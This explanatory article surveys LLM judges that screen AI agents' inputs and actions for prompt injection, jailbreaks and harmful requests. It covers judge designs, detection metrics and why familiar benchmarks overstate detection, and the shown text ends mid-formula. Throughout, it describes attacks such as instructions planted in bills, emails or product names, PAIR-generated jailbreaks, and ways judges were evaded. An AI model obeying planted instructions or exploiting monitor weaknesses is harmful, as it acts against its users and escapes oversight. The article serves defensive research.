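# LLM judges for detecting new attacks on AI agents, and how they fail

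## What does an LLM judge decide about an AI agent's inputs?

An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) instructed to classify text. In AI agent security, the text is usually something an agent is about to read, and the judge labels it as an attack or as benign. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) defines an agentic LLM as a system that takes in instructions and outside data, plans over several steps, calls external tools or runs code, and updates its memory with the results. The tools are the reason to check an agent's inputs, because hostile text that would only make a chatbot write a bad paragraph can lead an agent to make a payment or delete a file.

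### One task, from request to action

A banking task that *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) uses as an example shows how hostile data could enter an agent's context, the running text from which the model produces its next step. The task comes from *AgentDojo*, a simulated environment for testing agents against such data. The user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The context starts with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's request. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and the values to give it, and ordinary software carries out the call. The tool then returns a tool output, in this case a one-line record confirming the new password, which is added to the context. The agent has to read the bill to pay it, so the bill's text is added too, and the model writes the call that sends the money.

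Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, attribute the weakness to that shared context. They count the system prompt and the user's request as trusted and tool outputs as untrusted, because the agent does not fully control the environment that produces them. But the model processes everything as one sequence. Separators label the parts but don't force the model to treat them differently, so it can mistake a sentence in the bill for one from the user. Liu lists other places where outsiders write text that agents read, such as calendar descriptions, email bodies, reviews on booking sites, table cells, and answers on question-and-answer sites.

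A judge can work at several points on this path. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies classifiers at the point of entry, which receive a single piece of text, keep no memory of earlier ones, and either block it or forward it. In Liu's tests, the classifier screens every tool output before it enters the agent's context. A judge can also examine each proposed action before software carries it out. Finally, it can read the record of a finished session, as in the tests in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026). By then the judge can't stop anything, but it can show an analyst which sessions to look at.

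Claude Code, a coding agent, has checks at two of these points. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, one check reads file contents, web pages and other tool outputs, and adds a warning to the agent's context when something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. A language model then judges the riskier actions before they run. Anthropic keeps tool outputs from this judge because hostile text comes in through them, and accepts that the judge therefore lacks some evidence. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the judge cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

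An input judge decides what a text is meant to make the agent do, before the agent acts on it, whereas an action judge decides whether the user authorised a step. Liu gave each judge the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output was meant to push the assistant into anything beyond that request. Checking only whether the text contains instructions would be the wrong test because, as Wang and colleagues point out, agents often have permission to act on what they read. A user may tell an agent to follow a configuration file, or to do one thing if a web page reports a delay and another if it does not. The judge needs the user's request to tell that the file's instructions are legitimate.

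### Injections, jailbreaks and harmful requests

The terms for different kinds of hostile text have been used loosely, and Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, complained that people confused the two. By his definition, prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the untrusted text into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, to redirect it from the user's task. A jailbreak tries to get past the model's own safety limits, for instance by presenting a forbidden question as role-play. Schulhoff (2024) explains in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he had long treated jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until a public exchange changed his mind. Older datasets and articles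 may therefore mix the two.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) adds two more families. A harmful request asks for restricted content and may involve no trick. An extraction attack is an attempt to obtain hidden information, such as the system prompt.

A judge built for one family of attacks can easily miss another, because the families are objectionable for different reasons. A request for a weapon recipe is objectionable whoever sends it. An instruction to pay a certain sum into a certain account violates no content policy, so a classifier with a list of harm categories has no category that matches it. The instruction is an attack because it came from the bill and not from the user. Conversely, a judge that checks only for departures from the user's wishes has no basis for flagging a dangerous request that the user makes openly.

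Fomin found that a model can flag most harmful requests and still miss most indirect injections. The tests used about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, some with attacks inside emails, documents or tool calls. Llama Guard, which Meta built to label harmful content, flagged 97.4% of the harmful requests but only 27.4% of the indirect injections. A general-purpose Llama model acting as a judge flagged 85.8% and 7.1%, respectively. Both flagged fewer than 5% of the benign prompts. The judge's 7.1% comes from one wording of its instructions, so it isn't a limit on LLM judges in general. Fomin found that other wordings caught far more injections, though some also raised many more false alarms. Still, a good score on "unsafe prompts" is weak evidence that a model will catch indirect injections.

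### Judges and their relatives

Published comparisons often put LLM judges side by side with other kinds of classifier, such as trained detectors and guard models. An LLM judge gets its task from written instructions, so a defender can change what it looks for by rewriting them. A trained detector has learned to flag attacks from labelled examples and is usually much smaller. Of the fifteen that Liu tested, all but one have between 68 million and about 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 7 to 8 billion for the two LLM judges in the same study. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label content as safe or unsafe under a list of harm categories.

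An activation probe does not read the text at all. It reads activations, the numbers that a language model computes while it processes the text. Fomin's probe is a logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical classifiers, and it works from the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at the end of the user's message. It costs little to train, but it needs access to a model's internals, which rules out direct use with models that sit behind a closed interface. (Anthropic calls its screen for tool outputs a "prompt-injection probe" but does not say whether it is a probe in this sense.)

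The idea of using one language model to guard another is nearly as old as the term prompt injection. In September 2022, Willison (2022) wrote in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* that one of the most common proposals was to classify incoming text and reject it if it seemed to contain an attack. He was very confident that this was the wrong approach. That December, days after ChatGPT's release, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman proposed something similar in Aligned AI's *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking*, with a second language model vetting each prompt before the chatbot received it. The post was later edited to acknowledge that readers had got past the vetting by confusing the model about which words were the prompt and which were the instructions for judging it.

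In 2023, researchers also began using strong models such as GPT-4 to grade ordinary text written by weaker ones, because human graders are slow and expensive and older automatic scores only count overlapping words. *Llama Guard*, published that December, helped make a screening classifier a common design, according to Shire and Kim. Judges for agents came later, including AlignmentCheck, part of a 2025 toolkit from Meta. Abbasi and colleagues describe it as using a language model to compare each new action with the user's request and the earlier steps, and to flag the action if it serves an aim that did not come from the user.

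LLM judges were used to grade chatbot answers before they were used to detect attacks, and the jobs differ in two ways. Chatbot answers are normally not written to fool the judge, but an attacker has every reason to write an injection that does. A grader's random mistakes also tend to average out over a few hundred answers, whereas a single missed injection can be enough for an attack to succeed.

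### What makes an attack new

Attacks change, so a defender mostly wants to know how well a judge will perform on attacks unlike those used to build or tune it. Researchers use "new" or "unseen" to mean at least four different things, and a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

The attack may come from a new dataset. Fomin tests for this by leaving out one dataset at a time, training the probe on the rest, and scoring it on the one left out. The attacks in that dataset may use familiar tricks and have familiar goals, but they were collected by someone else and differ in phrasing and layout as a result.

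An attack may arrive in an input format that is new to the detector. The AgentDojo benchmark presents tool outputs as indented lists of labels and values, while τ-bench, a simulation of customer-service agents, uses a denser notation full of brackets and quotation marks. Liu took attack instructions from a third benchmark, InjecAgent, and placed them in product names in τ-bench's records, a field that a marketplace seller could plausibly edit. The training data for one detector, PIGuard, included most of these instructions as short prompts. When the instructions appeared inside the records, PIGuard did no better on those than on the ones missing from its training data. Classifiers that read logs of tool calls face a similar problem when a tool is absent from their training data. Abbasi and colleagues measure this as the share of calls in the test that go to tools in the training data.

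A judge may miss attacks that have a new goal. Liu tested a Qwen2.5-7B judge on emails, tables and code answers with planted instructions, taken from the BIPIA benchmark. With false alarms held to 1%, the judge caught 69% and 61% of two groups of attacks involving code. It caught 1% of the attacks that changed how the assistant answers the user's own question, for example by having it reverse the text. The judge had been asked about actions, and reversing an answer barely counts as one. Liu did not try other instructions, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from what the judge was asked.

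Finally, the attacker may revise the attack against the defence by trying a version, seeing whether it gets through, and changing it. Only this sense of "new" involves an opponent who responds, which is the difference between the two basic kinds of test. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, while in an adaptive test someone revises the attacks in response to the defence. *AgentDojo* describes its benchmark as "not a static test suite" and means it to accommodate adaptive attacks, but Liu replayed only the attacks that ship with it, which is a static test. Liu therefore calls the resulting detection rates upper bounds. Fomin also says that holding out datasets does not measure resistance to an adaptive attacker, and notes that Nasr and colleagues (2025) got past twelve recent defences with adaptive attacks.

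It is harder to know which attacks an LLM judge has already seen, because it wasn't trained on a known list of them. Its general training covered large amounts of public text, which may include the benchmark. Liu addressed this by adding a judge built on Llama-3.1-8B, whose training data ends in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo came out. A judge's instructions can also reflect familiarity with a benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues found that AlignmentCheck did well on AgentDojo without any training on it, but warned that the result may overstate its performance because Meta had evaluated the prompt on that same benchmark.

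### Hits, false alarms and rare attacks

Most classifiers return a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict: at or above it the input counts as an attack. An LLM judge can supply a score if the software reads off how probable the model finds "Yes" as against "No", which is what Liu did. If the judge returns only a word, it has one fixed setting. (Whether such a score deserves to be read as a probability is a question of calibration.)

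At a given threshold, the detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of attacks that the judge flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate is informative only alongside the false-positive rate. Many studies therefore report detection at 1% FPR. Liu chose the threshold for 1% FPR using the same benign outputs as the test, which slightly favours the classifiers, since operators of a real system have to choose it before seeing the inputs.

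AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, sums up all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks. Precision depends on something that TPR, FPR and AUROC all leave out, namely how common attacks are. If π is the share of inputs that are attacks, then

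precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose an agent's tools return 10,000 outputs and 10 of them contain an injection, a proportion assumed for illustration. Suppose also that the judge detects 57% of injections at a 1% false positive rate, about the same as Liu's Qwen judge on AgentDojo's tool outputs.

| | Injected | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | about 6 | about 100 | about 106 |
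| Passed | about 4 | about 9,890 | about 9,894 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Precision is about 5%, so roughly nineteen out of twenty alarms are false, although the judge wrongly flags only one benign output in a hundred. Catching all ten injections at the same FPR would raise precision to only 9%. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% while leaving detection at 57% would raise it to about 36%, so when attacks are this rare, reducing false alarms improves precision far more than catching more attacks. On a test set that is half attacks, the original judge would have a precision of 98%. Attacks or anomalies were similarly common in the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, making up between 16% and 86% of the samples.

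Their own measurements show that a judge with a good AUROC can still have low precision when attacks are rare. They ran AlignmentCheck on recorded AgentDojo sessions with two different models, judging the agents' actions rather than their inputs. The AUROC was nearly the same for both, 0.930 with an open Llama model and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. But under AlignmentCheck's own decision rule, the Llama version flagged 17.3% of benign sessions and the Claude version 3.8%. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, precision would be about 10% for the Llama version and 32% for the Claude version. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) reports the same effect for judges that look for hidden intentions in language model outputs, where GPT-4.1's precision fell sharply when only one case in twenty was real.

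The FPR is an average over the benign material the tester chose. Shire and Kim describe a trained detector that scored almost perfectly on ordinary held-out prompts but flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts about security. They built that set to provoke errors, so the figure doesn't estimate the FPR in everyday use. Everyday text can also cause false positives, though. PIGuard gave the password confirmation in Liu's banking task the highest possible attack score.

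False alarms also add up over a task. If each check has a false-positive rate p and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N checks is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) applies this formula to the sections of a long document. A judge with a 1% false-positive rate would interrupt about 9.6% of harmless tasks in which the agent reads ten tool outputs. In practice, the errors are only roughly independent. On τ-bench, Liu's Qwen judge at its default threshold flagged 4.4% of benign outputs and would have stopped 9.0% of tasks, while the formula predicts just under 10% for the average of a little over two outputs per task.

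How much an interruption disrupts a task depends on what the system does after the judge flags something. Liu assumes that the system drops the output or halts the task and asks a human, and therefore counts the task as lost. Claude Code instead tells the agent why an action was blocked, and the agent usually finds another way. It stops the session and asks the user to step in only after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total.

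## How is an LLM judge built?

Whoever builds an LLM judge decides what text the model receives, what question it answers, whether it has to reason in writing first, and what form its verdict takes. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) prints a judge's full instructions, so all four decisions are public. Le, Goh and Tang work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and one version of their judge screens messages to the country's public service chatbots. It checks what people type, not what an agent's tools return, so parts of the design would have to change for an agent.

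### From input to verdict

The GovTech judge receives the user's latest message and the conversation so far. It needs the history because an attack can spread over several turns that each look harmless. For example, a user might set up a fictional story early on and make the harmful request much later.

For an agent, the matching context is the user's request, which Liu gave to both judges, and the source of the text. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (Li, 2026) tested how much the source matters by presenting the same harmless text either as a user's message or as a tool output. A general-purpose DeepSeek model wrongly flagged 3.3% of short user queries when they appeared as user messages and 25% when they appeared as tool outputs. The suspicion has some basis, since a search query is unusual in an email. The model flagged none of the forum posts or encyclopedia passages, which do turn up in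 tool outputs, in either position. Testers who paste chatbot prompts into tool outputs may therefore measure a false-positive rate that real tool outputs would not produce.

GovTech instructs the model to ignore any fictional, academic, historical or code framing and assign the core request to one of five categories. Workflow instructions (such as "create charts"), factual overviews and safety knowledge are legitimate. Detailed methods of causing harm and attempts to bypass the chatbot's safety rules are attacks. The line between safety knowledge and harmful methods depends heavily on wording. For example, asking how phishing works counts as an attack, but asking how to identify phishing emails is legitimate. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it also classifies a student's question about how propaganda works as an attack.

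These categories fit a chatbot better than an agent. If a bill contained an instruction to pay a different account, GovTech's decision tree would probably accept it as a workflow instruction. Adapting the judge for tool outputs would require replacing the question about harm with one about whether the user asked for the action.

The model has to fill in a fixed form before it gives a verdict. It records the category, the level of detail, whether the request shows a protective purpose, and how much harm could result (high, medium, low or none). Together these make a draft verdict, which the model must then criticise in writing. If the draft verdict is "attack", the model checks whether the message could be an ordinary instruction in assertive language. If it is "safe", the model checks whether the message asks for harmful methods without a protective purpose. It then gives a final yes or no,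 with high, medium or low confidence.

Software turns the six possible answers into scores. A "safe" verdict scores 0.0, 0.2 or 0.4, from most to least confident, and an "attack" verdict scores 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, from least to most confident. With the threshold at 0.5, only the verdict matters, not the confidence. An operator who wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold to 0.7, which lets through the messages the model flagged with low confidence. Le and colleagues chose the scores by hand, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of such messages are attacks.

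### Results on chatbot prompts

Le and colleagues tested the judge on 770 benign and 159 adversarial prompts. They hand-picked the benign prompts from real traffic to the public service chatbots, including some that look like attacks. In one, a user demands a change to the system prompt, but only to keep replies under 600 characters.

An automated method called PAIR generated the adversarial prompts. In PAIR, one model writes a prompt, the target chatbot answers, a second model scores the result, and the first model tries again. The prompts were refined against the chatbots and never against the judge, so this is a static test of the judge. GPT-4o did both the writing and the scoring, so its scores helped determine what counted as an attack. Some of the labels are debatable. One published adversarial example asks how to organise a community movement in response to government policies, which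 in many settings would be an ordinary civic question.

The results use precision, recall (another name for the detection rate) and F1, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Like precision, it depends on how common attacks are in the test. The table gives results for four of the judges, for gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model from OpenAI that follows a written policy, and for Prompt Guard, a small trained detector from Meta. The false-alarm counts are calculated from the published precision and recall.

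| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms (of 770) | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.977 | 0.786 | 0.871 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.835 | 0.893 | 0.863 | 28 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.798 | 0.918 | 0.854 | 37 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.844 | 30 | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.886 | 0.736 | 0.804 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.403 | 0.157 | 0.226 | 37 | 0.04 |

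GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash have similar F1 scores but behave very differently. GPT-5.1 missed 34 attacks and raised 3 false alarms, while Gemini 3 Flash missed 13 and raised 37. Attacks made up 17% of this test, far more than most operators would expect to see. If only one message in a thousand were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 17% for GPT-5.1 and 2% for Gemini 3 Flash. (The GPT-5.1 figure is rough, since it rests on three false alarms.)

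GovTech deployed the Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite version, accepting a slightly lower F1 score to get a verdict in about 1.5 seconds. That delay may be acceptable once per chatbot message, but an agent that has ten tool outputs judged one after another would wait about 15 extra seconds. Le and colleagues also found that the judges sometimes gave different verdicts on identical input, even with the models' randomness setting at zero. Combining several judges brought them modest gains at best.

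### Reasoning before the verdict

The clearest evidence for GovTech's form comes from a comparison with OpenAI Guardrails, a software library that also gives a general-purpose model detailed instructions for detecting jailbreaks. With the library's prompt, the model gives a verdict and a confidence score directly, and an explanation is optional. Le and colleagues ran both prompts on the same models, and theirs had the higher F1 every time, whether or not the library's prompt included the explanation. They attribute this to the intermediate steps and self-criticism in their prompt, but the two prompts also contain different information about attacks, and GovTech wrote its own for the kind of chatbot in the test. The comparison therefore shows that instructions matter, but not how much of the gain comes from reasoning.

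Many models can also reason at length before they start their answer, and developers can switch this feature on or off. It was off for the results in the table. When Le and colleagues switched it on, with a limit of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the Gemini and Claude models and the "low" setting for the GPT models, F1 fell for every model they tried. They suggest that extra reasoning adds little when the instructions are already explicit. The form makes the model reason in writing either way, so the experiment compares some reasoning with more reasoning and provides little evidence about judges that would otherwise answer in one word.

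Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *PromptArmor* that the benefit of reasoning depends on the size of the model. They had Qwen3 models look for injections in AgentDojo's tool outputs. The 8-billion-parameter model missed 27% of attacks without reasoning and 16% with it. The 32-billion-parameter model made almost no errors with or without reasoning. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was unusable either way because it flagged 63% of clean outputs without reasoning and missed 76% of attacks with it.

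Reasoning can also cause a judge to fail, because the model may hit its length limit before it reaches a verdict. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that this happened in a test on Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks that players wrote for an online game. The software treated unfinished answers as "benign". The model hit the limit particularly on attacks, and the overall detection rate fell to 55%. A developer can avoid this by treating an unfinished answer as a reason to stop or ask a human, but this causes more interruptions.

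### Removing the injected text

If a judge only says whether a tool output contains an injection, the agent may still need a flagged output that it shouldn't read. *PromptArmor* describes a defence of the same name, whose judge also locates the injected text. An off-the-shelf model examines the tool output before the agent does and copies out any injected text it finds. Ordinary software then deletes the matching passage. Because models often change spaces or punctuation when they copy text, the software looks for the same words in the same order and ignores anything between them. The agent receives the rest and can carry on with the user's task.

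Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with a GPT-4.1 agent and four standard ways of presenting the attacker's instruction. Without a defence, the attacker reached 54.5% of the goals with at least one of the four, and this fell to zero when GPT-4.1 also acted as the judge. The judge detected 99.9% of the contaminated outputs and wrongly flagged 0.56% of the clean ones. The share of tasks the agent completed under attack also rose from 64% to 72%. This is the main advantage of removal over blocking.

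An older model, GPT-3.5, did much worse and depended more on its instructions. It couldn't explain the term "prompt injection" when Shi and colleagues asked, and it detected only 40% of the attacks. Adding a definition to the prompt raised its detection rate to 84%, but also raised its false-positive rate from 0.06% to 11.2%. The definition may therefore have made the model more likely to flag text in general, not just better at telling attacks from harmless text.

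GPT-4.1's results on AgentDojo are unlikely to come from recalling the exact text. When the model was given the start of each sample, only 3.5% of its continuations were close enough to the real ones to count as memorised. It could still have learned the general style of these attacks from elsewhere.

Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor adaptively, using a search program that generates new attack templates and keeps those that succeed most often. They ran it against the protected agent and took the five best templates. PromptArmor missed 2.3% of the resulting injections, and the attacker reached 0.3% of the goals. But with the same templates, the attacker reached only 37% of the goals on an agent with no defence, compared with 70% using templates the program had developed against that agent. The search seems to have found fairly weak attacks, so the low success rate is limited evidence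 that PromptArmor would withstand stronger ones.

PromptArmor did much worse in a later test. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentWatcher* that it reduced attack success on AgentDojo only from 22% to about 15%. It made almost no difference on summaries of long government reports, where attacks succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 86% for the same kind of attack without a defence. They used a version of PromptArmor from the PIArena testing platform and a weaker agent model, GPT-4o-mini. Shi and colleagues' own results varied so much with the judge's model and prompt that differences in set-up could explain much of the gap. The near-perfect figures come from particular models on one benchmark and may not carry over to other uses of the method.

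### Judging long contexts

Wang, Zou and colleagues argue that detectors get worse as the context grows, because a planted instruction may be a few lines in a very long document. Their system, AgentWatcher, first narrows the text by looking for the passages that most influenced an action the agent proposes, such as sending money. Because it uses the action to decide which inputs to examine, it falls somewhere between the input judges and action judges of the previous section.

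To find those passages, AgentWatcher uses attention weights, the numbers that govern how strongly a language model draws on each earlier token as it processes a new one. Let A(i) be the attention that the tokens of the action pay to token i of the context, averaged over the whole action and all parts of the model. The system then averages A over every run of w neighbouring tokens:

S(i) = [A(i) + A(i + 1) + … + A(i + w − 1)] / w

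The run of w tokens (10 by default) with the highest score marks an influential place. Attention tends to gather on a few tokens, such as full stops, that sum up the words before them, so the system also keeps the 150 tokens before the run and the 50 after it. It repeats this until it has three separate passages, about 630 tokens in all. If the agent's model is closed, a separate open model can supply the attention weights, as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did in the main tests.

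A second model then judges the three passages. It also receives a short version of the user's task, the proposed action and a list of written rules. One rule defines an injection as text that instructs the agent in a way that takes control away from the original task. Another exempts instructions that the task requires, such as those in a configuration file the user asked the agent to follow. The model writes a brief explanation, then answers "No", or answers "Yes" and quotes the injection. Developers can add rules, such as one that treats instructions in an email as legitimate if the user named the sender.

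AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 22% to 1% or less. When there was no attack, the agent completed 71% of its tasks, down from 73%. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use web pages, the attack success rate fell from 31% to 2%, and across six sets of long documents it never exceeded 6%. These figures measure attack success and task completion, so they don't translate directly into a detection rate or a false-positive rate.

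Most of the protection seems to come from the judge and its rules rather than from narrowing the context. When Wang, Zou and colleagues gave the same judge the whole context, attack success on AgentDojo was still at most 1%. Narrowing mattered more on some of the long documents. For one type of attack on a code-completion task, it reduced attack success from 10% to 3%. The judge is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that they fine-tuned on 20,000 examples, so it doesn't rely on instructions alone, but they report that it already did well on most of the datasets before fine-tuning.

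An LLM can also write the judge's rules. Rules that GPT-4o-mini wrote worked about as well as the originals, except for a set it derived from 100 training examples, which made the judge too strict and lowered task completion on AgentDojo to 65%.

The main drawback is that a check takes 8 to 10 seconds. Wang, Zou and colleagues recommend running it only before actions on a list of risky ones, such as shell commands or access to passwords. The judge would therefore not check an injection that works through an unlisted action. It also can't flag a passage that the first stage doesn't pass to it.

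### Fixed questions and probabilities

Typed judges are much faster because they generate no text. The best known is Jev, which the company TypeSafe introduced in September 2026. According to *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the developer supplies a text and one or more questions with fixed answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer. A question can be yes-or-no, a choice among up to 255 options, or a rating on a scale with 2 to 10 levels.

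*Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) gives the example of a customer who writes that an app crashes on startup. Asked which team should handle the message, Jev gives billing a probability of 0.03, technical support 0.95 and delivery 0.02. For questions of this type Jev also reports a confidence, which it computes from the number of options n and the highest probability p:

confidence = (n × p − 1) / (n − 1)

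This is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. For the app message, it is about 0.93.

A typed judge answers all its questions from a single pass over the text. According to *Think Before You Act* (2026), which checks an agent's proposed actions with Kev, an open model of the same kind, the compute needed for a check therefore doesn't grow with the number of questions. TypeSafe's recipe for screening messages has four yes-or-no questions about different harms, including whether the message is a jailbreak attempt, and one severity rating. A probability of 0.35 or more on any of the four sends the message to review, and 0.70 or more normally blocks it. A severity rating of 2 or more turns a review into a block. A judge built this way can't explain its verdict to an analyst or copy out the injected words for removal.

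Li, Huang and colleagues compared Jev with five LLM judges from the GPT and GLM families on three kinds of input, using 100 harmful and 100 benign examples of each. The results below are for unmodified examples, before the researchers tried to influence the judges.

| Inputs | Jev: detection rate | Jev: FPR | LLM judges: detection rate | LLM judges: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests from users | 79% | 27% | 79–89% | 9–17% |
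| Tool outputs with planted instructions | 97% | 0% | 95–98% | 0% |
| Phishing emails | 62% | 0% | 61–81% | 0–1% |

On the user requests, Jev took 0.7 seconds and the LLM judges took 4 to 24 seconds. Jev's false-positive rate was high there because it flagged benign requests that the benchmark's designers wrote to resemble harmful ones. Li, Huang and colleagues think Jev flags borderline cases because it applies each question strictly, and TypeSafe warns in its documentation that Jev answers a question exactly as written.

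The result for tool outputs is the most relevant to agents, but the test was easy. The benign versions had harmless filler where the attack would have been, so the judges didn't have to distinguish planted instructions from ones the user wanted the agent to follow. The judges raised no false alarms in 100 examples, but with a sample that small, the actual rate could still be around 3%.

*Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (Li) set a somewhat harder test by embedding attacks in 120 real passages from forums, financial discussions and Wikipedia. Jev detected 91% to 93% of them and flagged none of the clean passages. Laya, an open-weight typed judge, detected only about half, although it had caught 71% to 83% of standalone attacks. Typed judges also depend on how the developer phrases the question. Across several tasks, including injection detection, accuracy varied by 5 to 15 percentage points when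 Li reworded the instructions and drew new samples.

Typed judges also differ widely on other attacks. In the Tensor Trust test, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* found that a small typed judge, Tev1-0.8B, missed 89% of attacks at the default threshold. Three of the five larger typed judges detected 96% to 99% at a 1% false positive rate, more than the 87% detected by an 8-billion-parameter Gemma model that reasoned before answering. The test had only 150 benign examples, so one or two borderline cases determined where the 1% threshold fell.

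*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested what typed judges lose by not reasoning. The judges graded chatbot answers and did not look for attacks. On four of five benchmarks, a small version of Kev performed about as well as an ordinary Qwen model of the same size that didn't reason. On a benchmark that requires checking facts and logic, the Qwen model picked the correct one of two answers 84% of the time when it reasoned, while Kev did so 68% of the time. This suggests that small typed judges do worse on such questions more because they don't reason than because their answer format is fixed. With reasoning, the Qwen model took a median of 117 seconds per judgement on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev.

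## Why do familiar tests overstate detection of new attacks?

Developers usually test a detector by training it on part of their collection of attacks and benign texts and scoring it on the rest. The detector has not seen the test examples, but it has seen others from the same sources, so it can score well by recognising features that examples from the same source share. Outsiders often can't tell whether a published score has this flaw. Shire and Kim point out that the makers of some off-the-shelf detectors report results on private test sets that nobody else can check, and Liu found overlaps between released detectors' training data and public benchmarks.

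*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) shows how much familiar tests can overstate detection. Most of the study's 5,441 synthetic prompts combine one of 12 task templates with one of 48 short documents and an added instruction, which is either harmless or an attack. The trained detector correctly classified every prompt in a random tenth held back from the training pool, but 70.1% of those prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

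Akhi also built a test with new documents, in which 488 of the 811 attacks belonged to types missing from the training data: encoded text, instructions split into pieces, and other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with the 66% that calling everything an attack would have scored. Adding 24 examples to the training data raised the score on part of the test from 66.7% to 96.5%, so the missing types were not especially hard to learn, but the detector needed training on an attack type before it could recognise it reliably.

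### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

Researchers usually build large attack collections by combining public datasets, many of which contain only attacks or only benign text. Fomin combined 18 datasets and merged two of them for testing because they were so alike, which left 17. Six of these contain only attacks, five contain only benign text and six contain both. In the 11 datasets with only one kind of text, any clue to which dataset a text came from also reveals whether it is an attack.

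Mosscap, for example, contains more than 10,000 attempts to extract a password from a chatbot, and Fomin gave them all the same system prompt about a secret password. A classifier can label them all correctly by recognising that prompt, without learning anything about extraction. Two of the other datasets, LLMail and Enron, consist of emails. LLMail's come from an attack competition and are all attacks, while Enron's are ordinary business correspondence and are all benign. A classifier that learns to distinguish their layouts will do very well on more emails from either dataset, but may do badly on emails from other sources.

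Fomin measured the effect by testing activation probes in two ways on his 105,000 samples, 47% of which are attacks. Five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the samples, splits them into five parts, and uses each part to test a probe trained on the other four. Every dataset therefore appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead evaluates each probe on a whole dataset excluded from its training.

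With Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out testing. The chance that the probe ranks a random benign sample above a random attack therefore rose about 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. Fomin repeated the comparison with a Gemma model and two Qwen models. All four models exceeded 0.99 under cross-validation, then fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points under leave-one-dataset-out testing, and the smallest model fell the most.

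Results varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On one mixed set of jailbreaks and benign prompts, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the probe had not trained on that dataset, while on another it fell by only about a point. The Enron emails are all benign, so the fall in accuracy on them, from 99.2% to 82.6%, is a rise in false alarms. A probe trained on other Enron emails flagged 0.8% of them, compared with 17.4% for a probe trained without Enron emails, though the two figures come from different samples. An operator's own mail is closer to the second case, because the detector's maker will rarely have trained on it.

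Results for one model may not carry over to another. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which plants instructions in tool outputs, without having trained on that dataset. The probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing can be too easy if a similar dataset stays in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests and produce very similar activations in the model. When Fomin left out one of them at a time, the probe detected 71% of their requests, but leaving out the whole category lowered detection to 45%.

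### Shortcuts and failed remedies

To see what the probes relied on, Fomin first trained a classifier to identify which dataset a sample came from. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, each ideally representing one concept. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with under 6% for guessing among the 18 datasets.

Fomin then checked how much each feature's usefulness for detecting attacks depended on a single dataset. If w is the weight that a probe gives a feature after training on everything, and wᵢ its weight when dataset i is left out, the feature's retention is

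r = the smallest value of wᵢ / w over all datasets i

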